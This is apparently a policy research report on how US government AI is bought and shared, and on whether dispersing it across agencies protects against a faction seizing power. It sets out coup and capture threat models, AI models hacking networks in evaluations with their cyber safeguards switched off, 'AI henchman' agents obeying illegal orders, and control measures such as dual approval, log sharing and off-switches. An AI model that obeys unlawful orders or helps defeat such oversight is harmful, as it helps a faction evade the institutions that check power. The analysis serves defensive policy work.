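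Until now, a president who drove out reluctant staff also lost their labor. Bednar argues that presidents achieve their aims more through agencies' capacity to get work done than through tight control, and that attacks on the civil service have already harmed the performance of duties Congress requires. The prospect of losing capacity restrains even presidents who distrust the bureaucracy. AI would weaken that restraint if it could do the departed employees' work, and the argument that authority overrides separation depends heavily on this. While agencies need experienced people, a president has to bargain with them to some extent, whatever the Supreme Court allows. Once agencies no longer need them, the separate budgets and suppliers will remain, but there will be far fewer employees who might object.

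### What an elected president is owed

None of this makes presidential control illegitimate. If voters elect a president who promised faster decisions on disability benefits and the responsible offices carry on as before, voters cannot dismiss the officials who run them. In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that concentrated responsibility lets the public know whom to thank, blame and fire. He added that agencies shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress instead of standing above politics.

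Goldsmith put a similar point to Rozenshtein, asking why the result should be called a dictatorship if the AI obeys the law, given that the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same power in the hands of the party they oppose. He also described a different idea of democracy, in which a balance between president, Congress and career officials reflects the public's wishes better than any one of them. But he conceded that this makes the disagreement one about the unitary executive, with or without AI. He grants, too, that automated enforcement could treat similar cases more consistently than millions of fallible officials do. Bednar is more critical of unitary executive theory, writing that the public does not see presidential control as promoting accountability.

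The defenders are right that officials have no general right to ignore an election, but their argument justifies only letting presidents set policy, not removing the people and records that could reveal an unlawful order. A system that passes on instructions about wetlands can pass on instructions to audit the president's critics just as efficiently. Roberts's case for accountability also depends on voters getting another chance to vote the president out, which a leader attempting an executive coup is trying to prevent.

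## The case for consolidating government AI

Before its staff can use a chatbot, an agency has to pick a supplier, negotiate a contract, and persuade its security officials that the product is safe. Dozens of agencies have gone through this for much the same products. Supporters of consolidation think the repetition wastes money, leaves openings for hackers, and makes it hard to know what AI the government has. If they are right, anyone who values dispersion as a barrier to capture has to weigh that benefit against these problems.

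### Buying the same thing many times

Agencies used to buy most commercial software through resellers, each of which negotiated with each agency separately. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of contracting at the General Services Administration (GSA), argued in August 2026 that this left the government with duplicate purchases, inconsistent terms and little bargaining power, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Under OneGov, GSA bargains directly with the manufacturer and any eligible agency can order at the agreed price. GSA's *Buy SI* page (the letters stand for "super intelligence", which GSA now uses in place of "AI") listed these offers in late November 2026:

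| Supplier | Price | Who can buy | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 40% off usage | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal | January 2029 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 50% off usage | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal | December 2028 |
| Google (Gemini) | $0.47 per agency | Federal | February 2027 |
| xAI (Grok) | $0.42 per agency | Federal | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Federal | March 2027 |

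OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, according to GSA (2026). Of that, $1.4 billion came from AI deals that made tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. This is a real saving only if agencies would otherwise have paid the higher price, and many would surely have bought less.

The low prices may not last either. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argued in FedScoop that the government gives up its leverage when employees build their work around a product that costs pennies, because switching later is disruptive. Two of the largest suppliers have already moved to charging by use. Analysts quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) warn that such bills are hard to predict because suppliers reveal little about how they count and charge for usage, and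 that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the costs. Google's offer expired on a Sunday in November, and GSA's website did not show an extension until two days later (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

OneGov consolidates purchasing, but an agency that uses it can still run its own system. USAi goes further by giving agencies access to several companies' models through a platform that GSA itself operates. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes three parts: a chatbot, an API that connects agencies' own software to the models, and a console where each agency controls who can use which model and tracks spending. At the end of 2025, the models came from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. USAi is distinct from (US)AI, a small Maryland firm that won its own OneGov contract in October 2026, according to Konkel's *(US)AI becomes GSA's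 first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026).

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free trial and began charging for it in September 2026. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argues in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) that the service is worth paying for. He says GSA does the buying and testing once, which spares each agency months of security approvals and the need to run pilot projects on problems other agencies have already solved.

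Adoption of USAi has been modest so far. MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026, up from more than 20 six months earlier, and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk but gives the number as 16, so the size of the planned expansion is unclear.

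### What agencies say holds them back

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked 12 agencies about their difficulties with generative AI. Officials at ten said existing federal policy could hinder their use of it. Eight agencies had trouble getting technical resources such as computing power, seven were short of money, and six struggled to recruit or train experts. The General Services Administration, NASA and Veterans Affairs also reported delays while suppliers' products went through FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services.

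Sharing would help with most of this. One team of experts can serve many agencies, and agencies can reuse each other's security reviews, as GSA advises. Small agencies should benefit most. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offers its staff ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude, and more than 70% of them use at least one (Jamison 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). A commission with a few dozen employees could hardly test and secure four AI products by itself.

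But a shared platform does little about the most common complaint, which is that policies get in agencies' way. Some of those policies exist for good reason. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that privacy policy can stop them from sharing information with other agencies, and a person worried about capture would want to keep at least some of those restrictions. Consolidating the software doesn't require merging the records, although it may make a merger seem like the obvious next step.

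### Fewer systems to defend

Someone has to install security updates on every separate system, and people sometimes forget. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach. Agencies with far fewer security staff than the FBI can miss patches too.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the classic example of slow patching. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within about ten minutes (Moore et al., *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. An administrator in charge of all of them could have installed the fix in an afternoon.

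Staff also use AI tools that their employers never approved. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported doing so. An employee with no approved chatbot may paste government records into a personal account, where the agency cannot find or protect them. On USAi, by contrast, the companies that supply the models cannot see employees' prompts or documents, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*.

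This matters for capture as well as for ordinary crime. Forethought's scenario of officers hacking a military AI adviser assumes that they can break in. Ten separate systems may take a skilled attacker less effort to breach than one well-defended system if eight of the ten are out of date and unmonitored. The comparison depends on whether the government would spend the savings from consolidation on better defense, which can't be determined from the OneGov figures.

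### Knowing what the government is doing

Overseers cannot examine a system they don't know exists. Since 2020, US civilian agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of how they use or plan to use AI. GAO checked the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. The Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory.

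A shared platform could automatically keep a better record of how officials use it. Suppose a White House aide asked several agencies to search their files for the names of certain journalists. With separate systems, an investigator would have to know which agencies to ask, and each might keep different records or none. A single log could show every search for those names, who made it and when.

USAi does not provide such a log, at least under the trial policy. Each agency's administrator can see only that agency's prompts and responses, and the platform deletes them automatically after a limited time. The agency is responsible for preserving whatever the law requires and for supplying it to auditors. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026) that GSA sees which agencies use which tools, how many people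 use them and for what kinds of task. An investigator would therefore still have to ask each agency for its logs, and might find them already deleted.

A sensible reason for keeping the logs apart is that a faction could use a complete log to decide which employees to remove first. Officials who doubt an order might ask a chatbot whether it is legal, or how the law protects whistleblowers, and a complete log would show who had asked. Whether one log protects against abuse therefore depends on who can read it.

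### Uniform systems fail together

The main objection to the security argument also dates from 2003. In *CyberInsecurity*, Daniel Geer and six other security experts argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop. Because most machines ran the same operating system, one flaw could expose most of them, and attackers had a strong incentive to find one. Microsoft also tied its products closely together, which made leaving expensive for customers. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

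A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, and Geer promptly lost his job at a security firm that worked for Microsoft, but neither fact affects whether the argument is right. A better objection is that an organization with two operating systems needs people who understand both, and may end up defending both badly. The Slammer worm partly supports each side. It spread so fast because so many machines ran the same software, but the machines were vulnerable because so many different people were responsible for patching them.

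A later breach shows more precisely how separate departments can share a weakness. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials for email accounts. They got into the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, gave these numbers in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). State and Commerce had separate budgets, staff and secretaries, but the same key gave the hackers access to email at both.

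The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for more detailed logs and its security team had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Other victims on the same platform noticed nothing until somebody told them. One customer's independent monitoring exposed a weakness that the shared service had created for all of them, which is a fairly good argument for letting agencies that share a platform monitor it themselves.

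AI adds another kind of shared failure, because a model can give everyone the same bad advice even if nobody has hacked it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two employers choosing from the same applicants. Each can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, both miss any good applicant it undervalues. If one uses a recruiter, who makes different mistakes, that applicant has another chance. They prove that the algorithm can be the better choice for each employer even though they end up with worse hires overall when both use it. The model is about hiring, but the reasoning also applies to two government departments that each pick the best available adviser for a crisis and happen to pick the same one.

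Using different companies' models protects a government less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them in different ways. This suggests that models from different suppliers are not fully independent safeguards. However, the study used test questions, not attempts to recruit an AI for a coup, so it doesn't show that a trick that works on one model would work on the others.

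OneGov could also spread a common weakness beyond the executive branch. OpenAI's deal is open to Congress, the federal courts, and state and local governments. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that the company says the deal extends access to about 23 million people. A judge's clerk and an agency lawyer arguing before that judge could soon ask the same model about the same statute.

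### A shared platform with divided control

Government agencies can share a platform without giving one person control of it. Several proposals are meant to keep the savings and common security while making it harder for anyone to direct the whole system alone, but each depends on somebody who could switch the protection off.

The easiest option to arrange is a choice of suppliers on the same platform. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wants to keep several models so that staff can switch to whichever is best and suppliers have to compete. Staff could also check a suspicious answer against a rival model, which would make a secret loyalty in one product less useful. GSA could remove a supplier from USAi for everyone, an agency could block it for its own staff, and most suppliers could withdraw their models. The president can fire GSA's administrator, so in practice the president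 could have a supplier removed too. A choice of models also doesn't protect the parts they share, so someone who controls the accounts can lock a user out of all four models as easily as one.

Splitting the administrators' powers addresses this weakness. GSA's *Console* page offers each agency central control over its own staff's accounts, permissions and software connections to models, but GSA still runs the underlying platform. A stricter design would prevent anyone from making a government-wide change alone. If GSA wanted to add a standing instruction to every model, which is how a president might install the kind of filter Rozenshtein imagines, the software would reject the change unless a different office also approved it.

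Requiring approval from two offices would stop a rogue administrator or a hacker with one stolen password, but not a president who could give orders to both offices. Congress might want to hold one of the approvals itself, or give it to GAO, but *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) makes that difficult. The Supreme Court ruled that GAO's head could not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove that official, and a veto over how agencies configure their AI would probably count as executive power. Congress would have a better chance if it wrote the two-approval requirement into a statute. A president who removed the second approval would then be breaking the law, and an agency's employees or the people it harmed might be able to sue.

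Congress has a stronger case when it asks only to see what happened. The platform could automatically send inspectors general and GAO copies of its logs, or at least a record of every change to its settings. An administrator in the executive branch could turn this off, but the recipients would notice. A president can also remove some of them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and his administration dismissed the members of the board that had investigated the Microsoft breach. A federal judge later found the inspectors general's firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

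GAO is harder to disable because the president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the president nominates the head, and FedScoop reported in November 2026 that Democratic senators had questioned Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, about his independence. Sending records to several recipients, including committee members from both parties, would make it harder to silence them all. More people could then leak the records, so the logs should probably omit the content of employees' questions unless an investigator has a reason to ask for it.

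The most ambitious proposal is to build the refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even when the person in charge orders it. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that would obey such an order an "AI henchman", and they are especially worried about henchmen in government. A law-following agent at the tax agency would process audits but refuse to choose targets from a list of the president's critics.

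Some orders are plainly illegal, such as forging evidence or destroying records that a court has demanded. Competent lawyers disagree about many others. If the AI refuses whenever the law is unclear, its developer can obstruct an elected government. If it accepts the Justice Department's interpretation, it will rarely refuse anything the president badly wants. Refusing only in clear cases seems the most defensible, but it would do little against a slow coup made up of formally legal steps.

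Several parties could remove this protection. A supplier could train its next version to be more obedient, out of greed, under pressure or as part of its own plot. An agency could switch to a more compliant model, and anyone with a copy of a downloadable model, such as Meta's, can retrain it. FedTech reports that USAi adds no limits to those built into the models, so what an agency's AI refuses depends largely on the supplier and any restrictions the agency adds. Congress could instead require every model the government buys to pass a test of refusing plainly illegal orders, and have GAO run the test. A shared platform would make this easier, because testers could check a handful of models instead of hundreds of separate systems. They would have to keep testing, since a single change to the platform's instructions could weaken refusals in every agency at once.

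## How many systems a faction would need to control

The number of AI systems a faction would need to control depends on what it is attempting, and the history of coups suggests that the number can be small. Separate systems are a serious obstacle if the faction needs most of the state's AI to seize power, but they give it more targets to try if it needs only one or two critical systems.

### A few battalions

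Coup plotters have often controlled very little of the state when they began. The strategist Edward Luttwak, quoted in Quinlivan (1999), described a coup as infiltrating "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and using it to cut the government off from the rest. According to Time's *How to Seize a Country*, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 (5%) overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, and 3,500 from an army of 600,000 (about 0.6%) put General Park Chung Hee in power in South Korea.

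Forethought relies on this history to argue that a military's AI could become dangerous before all its forces were automated. A few battalions were enough, it says, provided they could stop others from intervening. Plotters therefore need a small force that obeys them and a way to keep a much larger one out of the fight. Often the larger force stays out because its officers think the plotters have already won. War on the Rocks describes the researcher Singh's interviews with officers from both sides of several coups in Ghana. Most told him that they had backed whichever side seemed more likely to win, whatever their own politics.

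The condition was not met in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. Fewer than 2,000 people seem to have joined, some of them fighter pilots. Even so, that was about four times as many as had succeeded in Ghana. The principal commanders did not take part, and the plotters detained only a few of them. Tens of thousands of President Erdoğan's supporters then took to the streets of Istanbul, leaving the plotters hopelessly outnumbered, according to *Why Turkey’s Coup d’État Failed*.

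AI would give a faction new ways to keep other forces from intervening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with privileged access to the best hacking tools disables some of the military's AI systems and uses the others to impose martial law. Disabling a system is usually easier than controlling it, so a faction might need to control only a few systems if it could disable the rest.

All these examples involve a sudden use of force. A leader who removes checks over several years would probably need more agencies to cooperate, though not all at once.

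### A simple model

Suppose a government has *n* separate AI systems. A faction needs at least *m* of them and has the same chance, *p*, of capturing each. If every attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that the faction gets enough systems is

B = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* systems out of *n*. This is the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of getting at least *m* heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin.

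A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in a shared model, could instead give the faction all the systems at once. If that happens with probability *c*, the total chance of capture is

P = c + (1 − c) × B

With five systems and a 30% chance of capturing each, the results are:

| Systems the faction needs | No shared failure (c = 0) | 10% chance of shared failure (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 83% | 85% |
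| Any three of five | 16% | 25% |
| All five | 0.2% | 10% |

A faction would capture a single consolidated system with the same defenses 30% of the time. Splitting that system into five makes capture much less likely if the faction needs all five, but much more likely if any one is enough. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *c* for a real government.

The chance of shared failure hardly matters when the faction needs only one system, but it makes the loss of all five about 42 times as likely. Adding more systems also cannot push the risk below that chance, *c*. If the government has 20 systems instead of five and the faction still needs three-fifths of them, the faction's chance falls from 16% to about 0.5% without shared failure, but only from 25% to 10.5% with it. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failure. Adding another system would then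 reduce the risk very little, so the government would gain much more from finding out what its 20 systems have in common.

Adding *c* also raises each system's own chance of capture from 30% to 37%, which may seem to bias the comparison against dispersion. Lowering *p* to keep that chance at 30% changes the results to 74%, 17% and 10%, so the pattern still holds.

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that a consolidated system may have better defenses. If pooling money and staff cut its chance of capture to 10%, and the five separate systems still had a 10% chance of shared failure, the consolidated system would be safer when the faction needs one or three of the five, and about as safe when the faction needs all five. Supporters of consolidation are counting on roughly this improvement. If capturing any one of the five is enough, each would need a chance of capture below 7% for the five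 together to be as safe as a single system at 30%.

The model also treats capture as all or nothing. If each system has a 30% chance of being captured, the average loss is 30% of the total whether the government uses one system or five independent ones. Using five replaces a 30% chance of losing everything with a high chance of losing something, which is better if the government can survive the loss of any one part.

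### What the faction wants from each function

The same part of the state can be easy or hard to capture depending on what a faction wants to do with it. A faction that wants the army to believe a coup has already won may need only one trusted communications channel to send the false message, so five channels give it five openings. But an officer who doubts the message can check it on another channel, and to prevent that, the faction has to silence or corrupt all of them.

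The garrison around a capital is similar. If any one of five units could seize the legislature unopposed, the faction is in the top row of the table. If the other units would fight, the faction has to win over or disable most of them, which puts it in one of the lower rows. Whether the units would resist one another matters more than how many there are. This is the idea behind counterbalancing, the practice of dividing armed force among rival organizations. Forethought also tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens and leaving any human insurrection to human soldiers. If the weapons obeyed this rule, capturing them would help plotters in the capital much less.

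To cut off funding to a particular court or agency, a faction usually needs to control only the system that pays it. Using separate payment systems for different agencies would not prevent this, but it would limit how many the faction could cut off at once. In the United States, the Treasury makes most federal payments, so AI that decided which of them to withhold would be a valuable target. Requiring a person outside the Treasury to approve any decision to stop paying a court might provide more protection than a second supplier would.

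The number of systems a faction would need for surveillance depends on how many people it wants to track. One set of phone or tax records may be enough to find a particular journalist. Tracking the contacts and movements of thousands of opponents would probably require records from many agencies, because each holds only some of the information. Spreading records across separate systems therefore protects an opposition movement more than it protects any individual member.

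The number of systems a faction would need to control varies between elections, so they don't all belong in the bottom rows of the table. American states run their own elections, so changing a national result would normally mean interfering in several states. But in 2000 a few hundred votes in Florida decided the presidency, and a faction that guessed the decisive state correctly would have needed to interfere only there. A faction that just wanted to discredit a result could need even less, since one real breach might give a losing president an excuse to reject the count everywhere. In a country where a single national electoral commission counts every vote, *n* is one and the faction's chance is *p*. Forethought is especially worried about loyal AI replacing staff in bodies like this, which exist to check people in power.

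A government can therefore get into trouble by applying one rule to every system. It has good reason to keep police records separate, but also to concentrate its best security staff on any system that could do great damage on its own. An official who identifies those critical systems by budget or size could easily overlook a small office that sends emergency messages to the armed forces.

### When unrelated systems fall together

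The value of *c* depends on whether agencies' systems were designed with the same AI, as well as on whether agencies buy the same product. If rival manufacturers all design their weapons with one developer's AI, the weapons could have the same flaws even if the developer is honest, and a procurement officer who compared only the manufacturers' names would miss the overlap. Forethought points out that an AI working in a hurry could reuse the same techniques and software, so a few vulnerabilities might be enough to compromise most of the military's autonomous systems.

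One attacker can also compromise systems that share no code. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including in major operating systems. An attacker who once needed a different specialist for each product might now need only one AI model and enough money to run it.

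The money needed to attack many systems has become quite small. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had deliberately left no way in. Eight months earlier, it had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a much weaker network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on the harder network cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At that price, attacking 100 similar networks would cost about $17,000, so the expense would hardly deter a faction from attacking many systems instead of one.

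The test made the models' task easier in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to expect an ordinary customer to break into a real company with the public version. They are less reassuring about a faction inside the government, which might have its own head start and might include the people responsible for watching the network.

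The difference between models matters more for dispersion than the final score. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models never failed in a completed run. The chance of breaking into this particular network seems to have jumped from near zero to near one between the older model and the newer ones. The same jump could expose five agencies at once if they defend their networks to about the same standard, even if they use completely different software.

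Splitting government AI into separate systems protects much less if a faction needs to control only some of them. When it needs three out of five, splitting helps only while its chance of controlling each one is below 50%. If that chance is 90%, the faction would control three or more 99% of the time, which is worse than the 90% risk with a single system. If it needed all five, its chance would be 59%.

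The institute tested only one network, however, so its result does not show whether a model that breaks into one network will break into another. Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that some targets are still much harder than others. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat the British test, solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a set that uses real software and hardware, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. An agency with unusually strong defenses could therefore hold out against a model that had broken into other agencies. After breaking into a network, the faction would still have to change what the AI running on it does, and keep anyone from noticing long enough to benefit.

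A faction would also need a model that would do the hacking. It might get one through a government's privileged access, through an insider at an AI company, or by downloading one whose safeguards it could remove. Models that anyone can download trailed the best by six to ten months on hacking tests in 2025, and the AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap. That later comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, and the institute cautioned that it did not show whether downloadable models would match the jumps that came afterward. RUSI, a British defense think tank, expects the ability to find vulnerabilities to spread, partly because OpenAI and a Chinese security company had already introduced or reported their own systems.

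Defenders can use the same tools. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. Forethought wants the people who secure critical systems to get powerful hacking tools first, and wants several parties to monitor those people, because someone hired to find flaws could exploit them instead. Done well, this would lower *p* for every agency, including small ones that could never afford such experts. But it would also create a team that knows the weaknesses of the whole government, and a faction that recruited the right members could raise *c* considerably.

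RUSI suggests that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as insider access. Most of the factions likely to capture a state already have insider access. Buying from another supplier does little to stop an official who has a valid password. But hacking tools cannot get past a second officer who must confirm an order in person, although bribes and threats might.

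Forethought proposes giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgment. Such a switch could stop captured machines even if all of them had the same hidden flaw. But if one switch covered the whole force, a faction that got hold of it could shut down every unit that might oppose its coup.

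## How many suppliers stand behind the separate agencies

The protection that separate agencies offer depends partly on how many of them rely on the same AI companies. The best public evidence on this in the United States is the inventory of AI use cases that civilian agencies send each year to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The inventory shows fairly well which agencies use AI, but it is a poor guide to which companies supply it.

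### What agencies report

Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 56 agencies that submitted something, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 that described individual uses. The rest probably had only off-the-shelf products to report. Five agencies account for just over half of the total: Health and Human Services (447), NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314).

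Many of these systems are not yet in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 1,040 that agencies had deployed and 440 that they were piloting, together 41% of the total. Another 1,479 were still being developed or purchased, and agencies had retired 314.

Government Executive reports that the total grew by 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. The difference comes from the 2024 figure. Government Executive used 1,757, which is close to the early count in the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. OMB's later file for 2024 has 2,133 entries, which puts the growth at 69%. Neither percentage reflects only new adoption. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was mostly because the agency had started including research projects in its reporting. Without NASA, the growth was about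 51%.

Agencies labeled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55. The label is a poor guide to which uses would interest a faction. Health and Human Services applies it to only two of its 447 uses, yet one of its agencies has two tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. These tools resemble the filter that Rozenshtein imagined, on a smaller scale, and are already in use. Eric Ueland, an OMB official and Trump's nominee to lead GAO, has suggested using AI to check policy documents against "presidential intent".

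The inventory has also become less useful for finding out whether anyone could refuse an order. In 2024, OMB asked whether each system could act without direct human involvement, and agencies answered "no" for more than 60% of entries. OMB dropped the question in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026).

The inventory's largest gap is defense. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and lets other agencies leave out national security systems. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found 1,743 federal contracts that mention AI signed since September 2023. The Defense Department held 1,319 of these. Its contracts could eventually be worth $90.7 billion, or about 99% of the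 total potential value, although the whole government had committed only $7.2 billion so far. The inventory therefore leaves out nearly all the potential spending. Brookings adds that it omits whatever AI DOGE used.

### Counting the suppliers

Government Executive found 102 entries that use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and 25 that use Claude. By this count, Copilot accounts for less than 3% of federal AI uses, which would make Microsoft a minor supplier.

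But 102 is far too low a measure of how much the government relies on Copilot. OMB lets agencies report 20 common tasks, such as summarizing a long report or drafting a memo, on a separate form without describing each use. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies that reported tasks this way named Copilot. The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, depends on Microsoft for much of its AI but adds nothing to the 102. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports only off-the-shelf AI products, and the commission uses Copilot for meeting notes, email sorting and first drafts.

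The number of users also varies enormously between entries. One entry may describe a model that a few scientists use, and another a chatbot for a whole department. Ueland said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. So even a perfect count of entries by supplier would not show how many officials rely on each company.

The high-impact uses should be easier to trace, because agencies must describe them individually. Even so, agencies named a supplier for only 115 of the 445. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces those names, and some of the companies appear repeatedly:

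| Supplier | Entries (of 115) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 9 | Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Transportation Security Administration, Secret Service |
| Microsoft | 5 | Energy, Social Security, State |
| Axon | 5 | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), US attorneys' offices, Marshals Service |
| OpenAI | 4 | Energy, Drug Enforcement Administration, Social Security |
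| Palantir | 3 | ATF, US attorneys' offices, State |
| Amazon | 2 | Pardon attorney's office, Labor |
| Google, Anthropic | 0 | |

Two of the Social Security entries list both Microsoft and OpenAI, so they appear in both companies' rows. No company accounts for more than 8% of the list, and most of the other companies specialize in areas such as license plates, medical claims or translation. High-impact AI therefore looks much more spread across suppliers than office AI.

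NEC is an important exception because its face recognition serves four law enforcement and security agencies. ICE reports that it gets the technology through Customs and Border Protection and has no contract of its own with NEC, so a search of ICE's contracts alone would miss the company. A faction that wanted to identify protesters could gain more from a weakness in NEC's software than from weaknesses in dozens of translation tools.

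Many of the uses with no named supplier could also depend on the same few companies. Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, named no supplier for any of them. The FBI listed three license plate readers and gave the supplier of each as "AI Service Provider", so they may or may not come from the same company.

### Suppliers behind the suppliers

The named supplier is often not the company that made the model. Contractors worked on 72% of the deployed uses whose developers Brookings could identify. Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC hold the most valuable AI contracts, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, and firms like these often build systems around another company's model. Brookings cites news reports that the Defense Department used Claude through its Palantir contract, so a search of contracts for Anthropic's name would have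 missed that use. Denford and colleagues report that 87% of suppliers hold only one or two contracts, which they see as a sign of a healthy market, but many of those suppliers may still build on the same few models.

OMB asks agencies for the supplier's name but not for the underlying model or the cloud it runs on. The closest question on its form is about each system's security authorization, and agencies answered it for only 46% of the entries that required it. Nobody can therefore calculate from the inventory what share of federal AI runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers. Adding questions about the model and the cloud would probably reveal more about shared weaknesses than any other change to the form.

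Public information suggests that a few cloud companies host a great deal of the government's AI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Amazon has offered Claude on its government cloud, and on separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret work, since late 2024. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, and four of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) run large cloud businesses, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. Two agencies could choose rival models and still rent both from the same cloud company. Sharing a supplier can expose both agencies to a single breach, as in 2023, when hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to get into email at the State and Commerce departments.

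This concentration can arise without anyone planning it. Webb studied the government's main statistical agencies and found that 46% of the AI they bought came from one company. He attributes this to when products passed the government's FedRAMP security review rather than to a deliberate choice. Separate agencies that each buy whatever has already passed the review will tend to buy the same products.

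### The states

The federal inventory doesn't cover the fifty states, and there is much less evidence about their suppliers. An April 2025 list of Oregon's AI tools, available from the Oregon Legislature, noted that Microsoft was about to give its government customers Copilot Chat at no additional cost with certain licenses they already held. This is one way a state that already uses Word can end up with the same AI supplier as the federal government without holding a competition or signing a new contract.

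States and cities can use some OneGov prices, and they buy together through cooperative contracts, in which one government negotiates terms that others can use. This tends to leave them with the same products, but cooperation can also improve scrutiny. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has written 23 standard questions for AI suppliers. But according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), governments struggle to make sense of the answers.

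Some federal agencies use suppliers' software through the states. ATF reports using Palantir "via access to external state LE [law enforcement] system" and gets gunshot detection from ShotSpotter through state and local systems. The Constitution keeps state and local police out of the president's chain of command, but the forces whose systems ATF uses share the same software with it.

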